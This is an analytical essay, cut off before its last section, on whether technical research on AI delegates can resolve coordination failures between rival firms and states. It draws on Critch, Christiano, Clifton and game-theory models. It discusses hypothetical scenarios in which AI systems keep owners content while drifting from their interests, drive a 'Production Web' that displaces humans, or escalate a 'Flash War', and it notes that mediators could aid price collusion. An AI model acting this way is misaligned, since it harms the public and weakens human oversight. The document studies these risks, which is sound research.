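# Can technical research on AI delegates solve coordination failures between rival firms and states?

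## What the dispute is about

Firms, governments and individuals let AI systems decide for them which supplier to buy from, what price to offer, or whether a radar signal means an attack. Most safety research on these systems is about whether a single system does what its owner wants. Fewer researchers study how competing owners, each with their own system, may all end up worse off than they needed to be. These researchers disagree about the solution. Some want better technology for bargaining and for making promises that a rival can check. Others expect the solution to come from law, contracts and public bodies, and doubt that computer science has much to add.

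Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley when he took up the subject, has used company boards as an example. Each board appoints an AI system as chief executive and meets with it regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down. One board, anxious about faster competitors, tells its system to carry on without the meetings. The system warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The other boards do the same for the same reason. Every board would prefer that they had all kept the meetings, but no board can bring that about by restoring its own.

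A board in this example is a principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. The system that decides or negotiates for it is its delegate. Alignment is the degree to which a delegate tries to do what its own principal wants. The boards are in a multipolar world, one where several powerful, competing actors all have AI and none is in charge of the rest. They have ended up in a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. It lasts because it is also an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A board that brought back its meetings while its rivals did not would only lose ground. The usual way out is an institution, which here means a lasting set of rules with someone able to apply them, such as a court, a regulator, a treaty body or a standards body. The dispute is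 over how much of an institution's work a technical tool could do.

### Four kinds of delegation

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES; Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a long agenda of technical research meant to lower the risk of human extinction. It classifies delegation by the number of people and then the number of AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person delegates to one system, as when a driver lets a self-driving car steer but takes over when it cannot cope. In single/multi delegation, one owner has several systems. A company's machines may each perform their own task but together waste energy or pollute. In multi/single delegation, several people are in charge of one system. The paper's example is a committee whose members want to discuss switching the system off without the system finding out. Multi/multi delegation involves several people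 and several systems, as when two self-driving cars carrying passengers meet. Each car has to respect the other while serving its own passenger well enough for the manufacturer to keep the customer. With many cars on the road, this balance also determines whether traffic flows.

In this scheme, a firm or state can count as one person if it is internally united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger did not settle when a firm or state meets that condition.

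"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" expects single/single delegation (one person delegating to one AI system) to turn quickly into multi/multi delegation (many people and many systems), for four reasons. Outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system. Its creators may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. They can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will build their own once they see that it is possible. The paper calls this the "multiplicity thesis" and draws from it a warning about progress on alignment. Research on one owner and one system helps researchers understand the harder cases, but products based on that research can create new problems. If a breakthrough leads companies to release many systems, each designed for a single user, the systems will interact in ways nobody designed them for. Better control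 over its own system may also make a developer in a race more willing to release it early.

None of this shows that the preparation must be technical, and Critch and Krueger themselves set out the opposite view. An optimist can say that people will coordinate by ordinary means when the time comes, and can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which states signed fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Another example is the internet's basic protocols, which came from a community with no formal hierarchy. A pessimist can point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms caused, or to the First World War, in which generals had not adapted to the machine gun. In a thought experiment, Critch and Krueger imagined that ten years later half of humanity could think a thousand times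 faster than before. Science and diplomacy might speed up greatly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

The pessimist's historical cases are poor parallels for the boards' predicament. Traders in 2010 and generals in 1914 did not understand what their new tools would do in combination, and more knowledge would have helped the traders. It does little for the boards, which understand their situation perfectly well and still cannot leave it. The optimist's treaty is a closer parallel, since every country preferred an intact ozone layer and each had some reason to let others bear the cost, but fourteen years is a long time in software. Critch and Krueger declined to predict who would turn out right, but made the value judgement that it is wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. That judgement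 leaves open how much of the effort should go to algorithms.

### The Production Web

Critch (2021) illustrates the worry with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival software firms build it into assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that adopt them pull ahead of the rest. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside the group. Their human workers leave with generous severance. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers, and when human-run banks prove too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Board members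 can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

Critch then retold the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or become insignificant. Every version ends the same way. Critch called what produces this ending a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is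 distracted, the group walks on and the straggler catches up. The person in front changes from street to street, but the group still arrives. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process on course because it rewards whoever produces faster.

A shorter story, the Flash War, is about states. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation. In one version the AI systems retaliate automatically, while in the other human officers read the systems' output under public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a single malfunction kills everyone. Critch granted that more reliable detectors would lower the risk, but they would not end the practice of deterring threats with threats, which he counted among the causes.

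If he is right, repairing or shutting down one company's system is not enough, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. He named two kinds of intervention and thought both arguably necessary. One gives every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other reduces competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduces demonstrably more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out what level is tolerable in any given industry.

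Critch also called avoiding unsafe processes a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. This brings him closer to the institutional camp than his reputation as an advocate of technical research suggests, because such rules need institutions to carry them out. Mathematics can be used to design an auction, for example, but it still takes an auctioneer to get every bidder to take part, and an auctioneer backed by a court to make the winner pay.

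The story is fiction, so it can show at most that the mechanism is coherent, and it gives no grounds for estimating a probability. The cause of the disaster is also unclear, because Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices. A reader can therefore attribute the disaster to ordinary misalignment. Several critics did so, and some added that well-aligned delegates would have avoided the disaster by bargaining.

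### Critch and Christiano

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that alignment research generally does little to prevent human extinction, although many researchers worried about extinction had chosen that field. He rated ten research fields for helpfulness and neglect, each out of 10, and described the scores as entirely subjective. For helpfulness, he gave 1 to preference learning, in which a system infers what its user wants. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision, received 7, and fairness in machine learning received 6. Accountability received 8, as did interpretability, which covers methods for seeing how a system arrives at its output. He gave only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment,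 because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, so he was not claiming that research helps just because it involves several agents.

Critch's reason for rating the other fields so highly depends on government. Legislators rarely demand what looks technically impossible. Companies can keep saying that nobody could meet a demand when the method for meeting it is ten years of research away, but this is harder when the method is a year away or already finished. Critch thought that anticipating such demands and publishing honest solutions to them was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for human survival. This is a good argument, but it makes the technical result valuable because a public body will later impose it. Daniel Filan, commenting on the post, pointed out that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, and that regulators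 influenced by established firms tend to be lenient with those firms and hard on newcomers. Research that makes a bad rule look legitimate does not improve coordination.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the same post that once single/single alignment works, there are two ordinary routes to the multi/multi case. Organisations as well as individuals can use aligned systems, and the systems can take part in markets and democracies on behalf of the people they represent. He agreed that many important problems would remain and asked which of them technical research could address. He thought the useful steps were to improve the relevant institutions directly, work that "will most likely not look like AI research", and to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society. He ranked improving institutions directly among the most important things anyone could do, but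 did not think computer scientists were the best people for either step.

Christiano doubted the particular fields that Critch had ranked highest, not technical work in general. Making AI better at guiding society is itself technical work, and he mentioned systems that help people negotiate or draft agreements. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to assume that the reforms AI requires are the same as those for good government in general. Experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal that AI systems tend to coordinate in some damaging way, which a new regulation might then prevent. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out.

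Critch answered that giving everyone a more capable and obedient assistant does not make a society healthier, and might only speed it towards a destructive outcome. He argued that a system also has to fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see how it works, that it benefits them and that it treats them fairly. Otherwise, people fight over what the system is doing and whom it favours. He thought such systems were necessary to bring the risk of extinction below something like 3% or 1%. When the two men discussed the matter again after the Production Web story, he added that Christiano might be underrating technical work that improves coordination among existing people and institutions. His example was the smart contract, a program that automatically carries out the terms of a deal. He said this technical insight had changed how people cooperate, although he did not expect it to save the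 world.

### Existence, adoption and a researcher's next year

Much of this exchange is hard to judge because the participants moved between three separate questions: whether a technical solution to a given failure exists, whether rivals would adopt it, and whether a researcher should spend the next year working on it.

An example from Critch and Krueger shows the difference between having a technical solution and getting it adopted. The imaginary Alpha Institute fears the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology, so each gives the other some control over its use of the technology. The simplest way to do this is with a computer that runs a program only after several parties have typed their passwords. Such computers have long existed, but to adopt one, each institute must expect to gain from the exchange and trust the other not to block the machine so often that it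 becomes useless. Critch and Krueger saw the same difficulty on a larger scale, where a system to protect the whole world from dangerous AI might never come about because countries could not agree on who should govern it.

What a researcher should do next depends partly on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they release a system once its reliability reaches some level X. Research that improves reliability then leads to an earlier release, with reliability still at X. Christiano proposed that companies consider several qualities together and release when, for instance, reliability plus speed reaches a total Y. If Y is 10, a company might release a system with 4 points of reliability and 6 of speed without the research, and one with 6 points of reliability and 4 of speed with it, so the public gets a safer product. Both argued from their own sense of how companies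 behave. The case for moving to other fields is stronger if Critch's model is nearer the truth, because such research then adds little safety, and weaker if Christiano's is. Under either model, the research does not bring the boards closer to restoring their meetings.

Adoption got the least attention of the three questions, and it is as much a problem for institutions as for algorithms. Christiano's first step was to improve institutions, but somebody has to agree to the improvement. In the version of the Production Web where governments demand reports from the companies, the rules fail because states compete for business just as firms do, and no regulator has authority over the states.

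## What better aggregation changes and what it leaves alone

Anyone judging whether a technical tool could fix a coordination failure should first write the failure down as a game, listing who chooses, what each party can choose, and how much each party likes every combination of choices. The example of the boards that stop meeting their automated chief executives needs only two firms, each of which either keeps its check-ins or drops them. The payoffs below are invented. Firm A's payoff comes first, and a higher number means that the firm's board likes the outcome better.

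| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them, because it takes business from a slower rival. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A therefore does better by dropping them whatever B does, which makes dropping them A's dominant choice in game theory. B is in the same position, so both drop their check-ins and get 2 each when they could have had 3. The argument depends only on the order of the four numbers. Any failure with this order is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard textbook case in which each side acts in its own interest and both end up worse off.

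Suppose A's directors disagree about growth, safety and reputation, but have a perfect method for settling their differences, and their chief executive follows the result exactly. The directors may well be happier, but the payoffs in the table already represent what the board wants after all its members have been heard. So even if B adopts the same method, both firms will still drop their check-ins.

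There is one exception: a better method might give weight to people whom the board used to ignore, and this could change the payoffs themselves. If the same pension funds own most of both firms, and each board starts to count the funds' holdings in its rival, then each board cares about the two firms' total payoff. That total is 6 when both keep, 5 when one drops and 4 when both drop, so neither board has a reason to drop. Rival states have no common shareholders, and the founders of rival firms seldom want to be treated as if their firms did.

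Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They separated control, or how well each delegate serves its own principal, from cooperation, or how well the delegates do together. They measured loss as the gap between the best average payoff the parties could reach and the average they actually get, divided by the distance between everyone's worst payoff and everyone's best. For the boards this is (3 − 2) / (4 − 1), or one third. They showed that even with perfectly aligned and fully capable delegates, a game with two players and two choices can have a single equilibrium in which the loss is arbitrarily close to total. For example, changing the boards' 3 to 3.99 and their 2 to 1.01 raises the loss above 99 per cent. The proof establishes that such games exist, but not how often firms or states face them.

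### What an aggregation rule works out

Aggregating preferences across the two firms looks more promising than aggregating them within each firm. An aggregation algorithm takes the preferences of several principals and returns one decision or objective. There are three well-known ways to build such an algorithm.

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each party's utility (a number for how much the party likes an outcome) by a weight and adds the results. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of this method in 1955. He assumed that a group and each of its members obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group must then rank options by some weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. With equal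 weights, the boards' best outcome is that both keep their check-ins. If A has more than two thirds of the weight, the best outcome is that A drops its check-ins while B keeps them.

John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, starts with what each party would get without a deal, which is 2 for each board. It then selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that starting point. When both boards keep their check-ins, each gains 1 and the product is 1. An outcome in which A alone drops them is excluded because B would get less than it does without a deal. Unlike a weighted sum, Nash's method does not require comparing A's utility with B's, since doubling all of one party's numbers leaves the choice unchanged.

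Voting needs even less information, because most voting rules use only people's rankings of the options. If the boards vote on whether everyone should keep the check-ins or everyone should drop them, they vote unanimously to keep them.

Equal weights, Nash's method and a vote therefore all give the same sensible answer, but the boards already agreed on it. Each board still decides for itself what to do afterwards, and A still gets 4 by dropping its check-ins while B honours the result. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three familiar arrangements that fail to resolve the dilemma because they also leave the selfish choice dominant: players talking beforehand without obligation, one player publicly committing to a choice, and a third party recommending an action to each player.

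A recommendation can be enough in a very similar game. Suppose a firm that drops its check-ins alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust it. A then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps its check-ins or drops them. This gives two equilibria, and the boards may be stuck in the worse one only because each expects the other to stay there. A published vote could move them to the better one, and neither would want to go back on it. Many technical standards work like this, since a manufacturer that departs from the agreed plug mostly harms itself. In a real case, the number most worth estimating is therefore how much a firm would gain by defecting when everyone else complies.

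### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet three modest conditions and still give a consistent group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings. The first condition is that if everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how its members rank those two. The third is that no member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a consistent ranking. If three partners rank three designs as ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

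Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum avoids it by also using how strongly people feel, but someone has to find that out, and people can lie about it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting has a similar problem. If a rule picks one winner from three or more possible winners, and voters may have any preferences, then either one voter is a dictator or some voter will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. So no such rule without a dictator can guarantee honesty, but the theorem does not show how often lying would help a voter or how easily a voter could find a lie that works.

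Neither theorem explains what went wrong for the boards, who agree that keeping is better for both and have no reason to lie about it. Arrow's theorem is therefore not a reason for pessimism about their case, and a cleverer voting rule would not solve their problem.

### A mediator that both firms can sign up to

Suppose both firms trust an outside service that offers to manage their check-ins on published terms. If both firms sign up, the service keeps the check-ins for both, but if only one does, it drops that firm's check-ins. Game theorists call such a service a mediator. Each board now has three choices.

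| | B keeps | B drops | B signs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **A signs up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Signing up is never worse for A than staying outside, and it is sometimes better. If B stays outside and keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by signing up, because the mediator drops A's check-ins, and A would also get 4 by dropping them itself. If B stays outside and drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by either signing up or dropping its own. If B signs up, A gets 3 by signing up but only 2 by staying outside and dropping its check-ins, because the mediator then drops B's. In all three cases, A does worse by staying outside and keeping its check-ins than by signing up. The same is true for B.

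This idea comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, who called the result a mediated equilibrium, meaning that everyone signing up is an equilibrium under the mediator's terms. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz applied the same protocol to a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. He pointed out that the two players also have no reason to change course together, since no other outcome is better for both. Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that in symmetric games, where the players' positions are interchangeable, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff through such an equilibrium. Real rivals are rarely so evenly matched, and a weaker or stronger one may want a side payment before it signs.

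The mediator succeeds without a better aggregation rule, and following one too closely would make its offer fail. Suppose A has signed up, while B has stayed outside and dropped its check-ins. The two firms' total payoff is 5 if A keeps its check-ins and 4 if A drops them, so a mediator that always maximised the total would keep them, leaving A with 1 and B with 4. Signing up would then be the same as keeping the check-ins unprotected, and both boards would be back in the original dilemma. The first mediator's offer works because, whenever one firm stays out, that mediator chooses an outcome that is worse for the pair as a whole.

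In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) found a related difficulty with software that learns by trial and error. They trained a mediator alongside the agents it served, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total welfare, agents sometimes did not sign up, either because its aims differed from theirs or because they could gain by exploiting those who had signed up. They addressed this by adding training constraints that required the mediator to make signing up worthwhile for each agent. They also varied how long agents had to stay signed up, and found that longer periods gave the mediator more power.

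That finding fits the boards' case, which depends on the signature being binding. A mediator cannot force anyone to accept its offer, as Tennenholtz stressed, but a player who accepts is committed to whatever the protocol prescribes. If A could sign and then secretly tell its chief executive to skip the meetings, it would get 4 instead of 3, and B, foreseeing this, would have little reason to sign. The model assumes that such cheating cannot happen, but real firms need something to prevent it, usually a contract that a court will enforce. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in game theory, describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each party's promise to perform depends on the other's. Delegates that can read each other's code might bind themselves with less help from a court.

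Another weakness of the offer is that it leaves an equilibrium in which both firms stay out and drop their check-ins. If its rival stays out, a firm gets 2 whether or not it signs. In the table, signing has no drawbacks, so a board loses nothing by doing it. If signing has even a small drawback, such as fees or giving an outsider some control, a board that expects its rival to stay out will stay out too. Both would still sign if each expected the other to, as long as the drawback was smaller than the 1 point each gains. A public recommendation would then be useful again, because it can change what each board expects.

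Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models, none newer than 2025, in four social dilemmas including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without a mechanism, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts that attached payments to particular actions. In a simulation where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, average payoffs rose to almost exactly 1 under a mediator or a contract, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism.

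An aggregation rule contributed to these results. Each model proposed a mediator, and the models then held an approval vote, in which each could approve any number of proposals. Without the vote, they would have had to guess which of several similar offers the others would accept. But the vote only chose the agreement, and the models' payoffs depended on the software carrying it out. The experiment did not test a vote whose result the models could ignore, so the claim that the vote alone would have failed rests on the theory. The software also made every signature binding at no cost, which rival firms find hard to arrange.

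Some models still did poorly with a mediator. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, averaged only 0.24 because it often failed to hand over its decision when doing so was in its interest. Tewolde and colleagues also warned that cooperation among agents may harm everyone else. Two firms that want to keep prices high face the same payoff table as two firms that want to keep their check-ins, and a mediator would help them just as much.

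### When the principals share one system

Once both boards have signed up, a single system acts for both and has to settle matters on which they may disagree, such as how often the meetings take place. This is multi/single delegation, and Critch and Krueger gave it separate research directions from multi/multi delegation. A joint venture, a standards body or a consortium that trains a common model starts from this position because its members have already joined. The aggregation rule then determines what they get.

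The choice of rule can make a large difference. Suppose one plan gives two partners 9 and 1, while another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian rule, which maximizes the total payoff, selects the first plan, while an egalitarian rule, which maximizes the payoff of whoever is worst off, selects the second. Technical skill can't show which rule the partners ought to adopt, but a designer can tell them what each rule would do.

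Even when delegates are perfectly aligned, someone must still choose how much weight each principal's preferences get. Sourbut and colleagues showed that if such delegates are also fully capable and cooperate perfectly, they will reach an outcome that no principal could improve on without making another worse off. That outcome may still not give the principals the highest total welfare. A delegate can rank every option exactly as its principal does but express the strength of those preferences on a different scale. The delegates' joint decision can then give some principals more weight than they would have had if the principals had decided for themselves.

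Lying becomes a practical problem here too. Suppose two partners share a chief executive, and the number of check-ins each year is the average of what they ask for. One wants twelve and the other four, so honest requests produce eight. The partner who wants four can ask for none and bring the average down to six. If a third partner wants eight, the designer can use the middle request instead of the average. The result is then eight, and the partner who wants four cannot lower it by asking for none. This works because each partner has one favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply to preferences restricted like this, and a better aggregation rule solves the problem.

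*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a harder case, in which a robot watches several people work, infers what each of them values, and then acts for the group. A person who knows this can exaggerate their preferences. The paper gives a quick way to compute the most profitable exaggeration against one widely used family of learning methods, so designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to work out. It compares the problem to what happened with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Pranksters sent Tay extreme messages, and in less than a day it was mixing racist comments into its posts.

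Fickinger and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to have the AI learn from work whose results matter to the people doing it. If two firms share a warehouse robot that learns from how their staff stack their own goods, a firm that stacks badly to mislead the robot is left with badly stacked goods. The researchers proved that people always do best by acting honestly when they care enough about the direct results of their own work compared with what the robot does later. A smaller stake also helps. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from one third to one ninth when voters cared as much about the direct consequences of their own choice as about the result of the vote.

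A shared system also has to keep its members. If the partners use a weighted sum and A has more than two thirds of the weight, the system will drop A's check-ins and keep B's. B then gets 1, which is less than the 2 it would get with no agreement, so it has good reason to leave. Nash's bargaining solution avoids this because it never gives a party less than it would get without a deal. But even under Nash's rule, if B can leave while A must still keep its check-ins, B gets 4 by leaving and 3 by staying.

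## Would well-aligned delegates settle the matter themselves?

Suppose each board's automated chief executive really wants what its board wants. It can work out at least as well as an outsider that every firm loses if they all drop their check-ins, so it is not obvious why it would let that happen. Several readers of the Production Web story raised this objection with Critch in 2021. One said that a good chief executive would explain the danger to its board, propose a scheme that leaves every company better off, and then approach the rivals, many of whose own systems would already be looking for a similar deal. If so, alignment research will produce cooperation between delegates as a by-product, and nobody needs to study it separately.

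Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that the delegates need not be good at cooperation to begin with, because the owner of an aligned but uncooperative system can ask it to design a cooperative one. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to rebuild themselves to cooperate if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She called it plausible that solving single/single alignment would also solve the cooperation problem, but wanted more research on the question.

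Suppose firm A, facing the boards' payoffs, rebuilds its chief executive so that it keeps the check-ins only when it can see that B's is built the same way. If B has not rebuilt, A drops its check-ins and gets 2, as before. If B has, both get 3. Any chance that B has rebuilt, however small, therefore makes rebuilding worthwhile for A, provided that A loses nothing by doing it. If A puts the chance at one in twenty, its expected gain is 0.05 points, so a redesign that loses it 0.1 points through delay would leave it worse off. A also needs some way to see how B's system is built.

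Another commenter imagined two systems whose aims are 90% human values and 10% control of resources. If they have learned to play whatever equilibrium they find, and the only one is ruthless competition, they may make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are nearly aligned. The commenter doubted that developers would build aligned systems this way. A system that picks plans its overseer would approve of would avoid that equilibrium, because people would not approve of it. But people would be rejecting the joint outcome, while a delegate that answers to one board needs approval only for that board's next step. In Critch's example, each board approves of dropping its own check-ins.

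Critch replied that by the time a frank talk with the board might help, the board has already told its system to stop having such talks. He agreed that the solution is a bargain between the companies, but saw no reason to expect one and mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle. Christiano thought this was simply misalignment. He wrote that a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating near-perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies to alignment only if errors compound and nobody corrects them.

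An AI chief executive that warns its board and then obeys is trying to do what the board wants, so the first steps of the story can happen with well-aligned delegates. The ending is harder to reconcile with good alignment. Christiano asked why machines that still secure electricity and new factories for themselves would fail to secure food and oxygen for the shareholders they serve, and Critch answered that alignment had greatly deteriorated by then. Christiano granted, however, that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

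### When the principals are states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, applied the objection to governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. The AI industry was even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. The powers are few enough to bargain and strong enough to accept large losses and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman concluded that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the risk.

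Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought it unlikely. His argument also depends on the superpowers being able to stop small firms and countries before they catch up. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* treats this condition as likely to fail. If nobody uses the first obedient, self-improving systems to prevent others from building their own, more and more people will command one until there is a disaster. However good their negotiators are, three hundred owners may be unable to reach a deal that three governments could.

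Shulman was sceptical of technical research on multi-agent learning, partly because he thought capable aligned systems could do the research themselves, and partly because he expected the more important coordination problems to arise earlier, among people, while developers were still building those systems. The second reason limits the first, because aligned delegates cannot negotiate an end to a race that finishes before they exist.

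### How capable delegates can still fail

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out two conditions that must hold for research on conflict, separate from work on alignment, to be worth doing. The first is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, will not always avoid costly conflict. The second is that intent alignment is either not sufficient or not necessary for avoiding it. Alignment is not sufficient if aligned systems could still enter conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection, and it is not necessary if researchers can make even a misaligned system less prone to conflict. The analysis does not cover wars that overseers really want.

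Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict the same way as a coordination failure. Rational agents can end up in such a conflict because they hide information from each other or cannot make binding promises. For example, two countries may both want a holy site that they cannot divide. Drawing lots would be less destructive than a war, but the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result. The countries' delegates could still fight even if they both fully understood this.

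AGIs might be much better than people at making such promises. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why this may come too late. Designing a more transparent successor may take so long that whoever tries it first falls dangerously behind, which is the same problem the boards face. Systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Some limits might be permanent, because finding out how willing a very complex party is to fight could require simulations that use a lot of computation.

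Even delegates that can make perfectly binding promises can still make incompatible ones. Suppose two delegates must divide a market worth 10, and each irrevocably commits to a demand before learning the other's. If the demands add up to more than 10, the firms fight and both get nothing. Each delegate thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will demand 4 and a 20% chance that it will demand 6. Demanding 4 earns 4 for certain, while demanding 6 earns 4.8 on average, so both demand 6 and get nothing. Each delegate did its best for its owner on the evidence it had, and a stronger commitment device would only have made the demands harder to withdraw.

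Clifton warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because actors whose threats are more credible may make more of them. As one remedy, he suggests a manual for human overseers on which ways of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their systems. He also suggests a series of fallback bargaining procedures, each of which starts if commitments made under the previous one clash.

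An aligned delegate could also ask its overseers before committing them to anything. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe circumstances in which this would not help. The overseers may already have locked in a design that cannot solve the problem, the system may have accidentally distorted their preferences, or a catastrophe may have left them unable to step in. Asking also takes time, and the boards gave up their check-ins to save time.

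The case that alignment may be unnecessary depends mainly on how developers train their systems. Suppose a developer pits agents against each other in pairs and keeps whichever scores higher. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 is more likely to be kept, so the training favours spite. Clifton proposes finding and removing such incentives. A developer can do this without knowing exactly what goals the agents will end up with, so it might help even if alignment later fails.

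One objection is that aligned assistants could do most of this research later, and much faster. Clifton and his co-authors accept that this should change priorities. They think researchers should concentrate on how to use such assistants safely in bargaining and postpone whatever can wait. The remaining work concerns choices that people will make before the assistants are good enough to advise them, or while people are handing over control. Clifton and his co-authors show that such work could matter, but they expect the real disagreement to be about how likely and how large the conflicts are, and they offer few concrete cases from which to estimate either.

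### Knowing whether to trust a delegate

In the 2021 discussion, a commenter retold the Flash War with aligned systems that are bad at military bargaining but that leaders wrongly believe are excellent at it. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and the war then moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI advanced enough to be given control of nuclear weapons should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk and should warn its leaders.

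The commenter answered that leaders who have seen a system outperform people in many fields may assume that it also bargains better than they do, especially if a rival is deploying quickly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders can take back control, they may not want to once a war has begun, because their delegates still seem better placed to fight it. If leaders do judge their systems' bargaining skill correctly, it may be because researchers have built simulations to test it and tools to examine how the systems reason about one another.

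This reply to Shulman's argument holds even if he is right about the systems. Leaving coordination to delegates is safe only if they are competent and their principals have good reason to believe they are, and someone has to test the delegates to provide that reason. The tests must also resemble the real situation, because a delegate that bargains well against people may do badly against a copy of itself or a rival trained to exploit it.

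Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, question whether bargaining skill comes with general ability. They argue that most AI research trains a system as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once developers deploy the system, other actors respond to it, and the world no longer matches its training data. For example, a pricing system trained on last year's market will face competitors that react to its prices. Trivedi and colleagues propose testing systems against counterparts that adapt, and designing institutions into AI systems from the start.

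Their argument is about a style of training, and some evidence counts against it. Most of the ready-made language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did well with a mediator or a contract. But the experimenters supplied the mechanism and guaranteed that it would work. The automated chief executive in the original objection has to find a mechanism itself and persuade rivals to rely on it.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* raises a problem that testing cannot solve. People want conflicting things, and aligned systems would act on those wishes too quickly for existing human procedures to settle the conflicts. No AI system can settle them either, because not everyone affected has accepted it as a judge. The paper concludes that only democratic procedures can secure that acceptance, which is too strong, since rival firms often accept arbitrators whom nobody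 elected and undemocratic states sign treaties. But the principals themselves must agree to be bound, and a delegate's skill in negotiation does not give it the authority to bind them.

### How quickly competition erodes values

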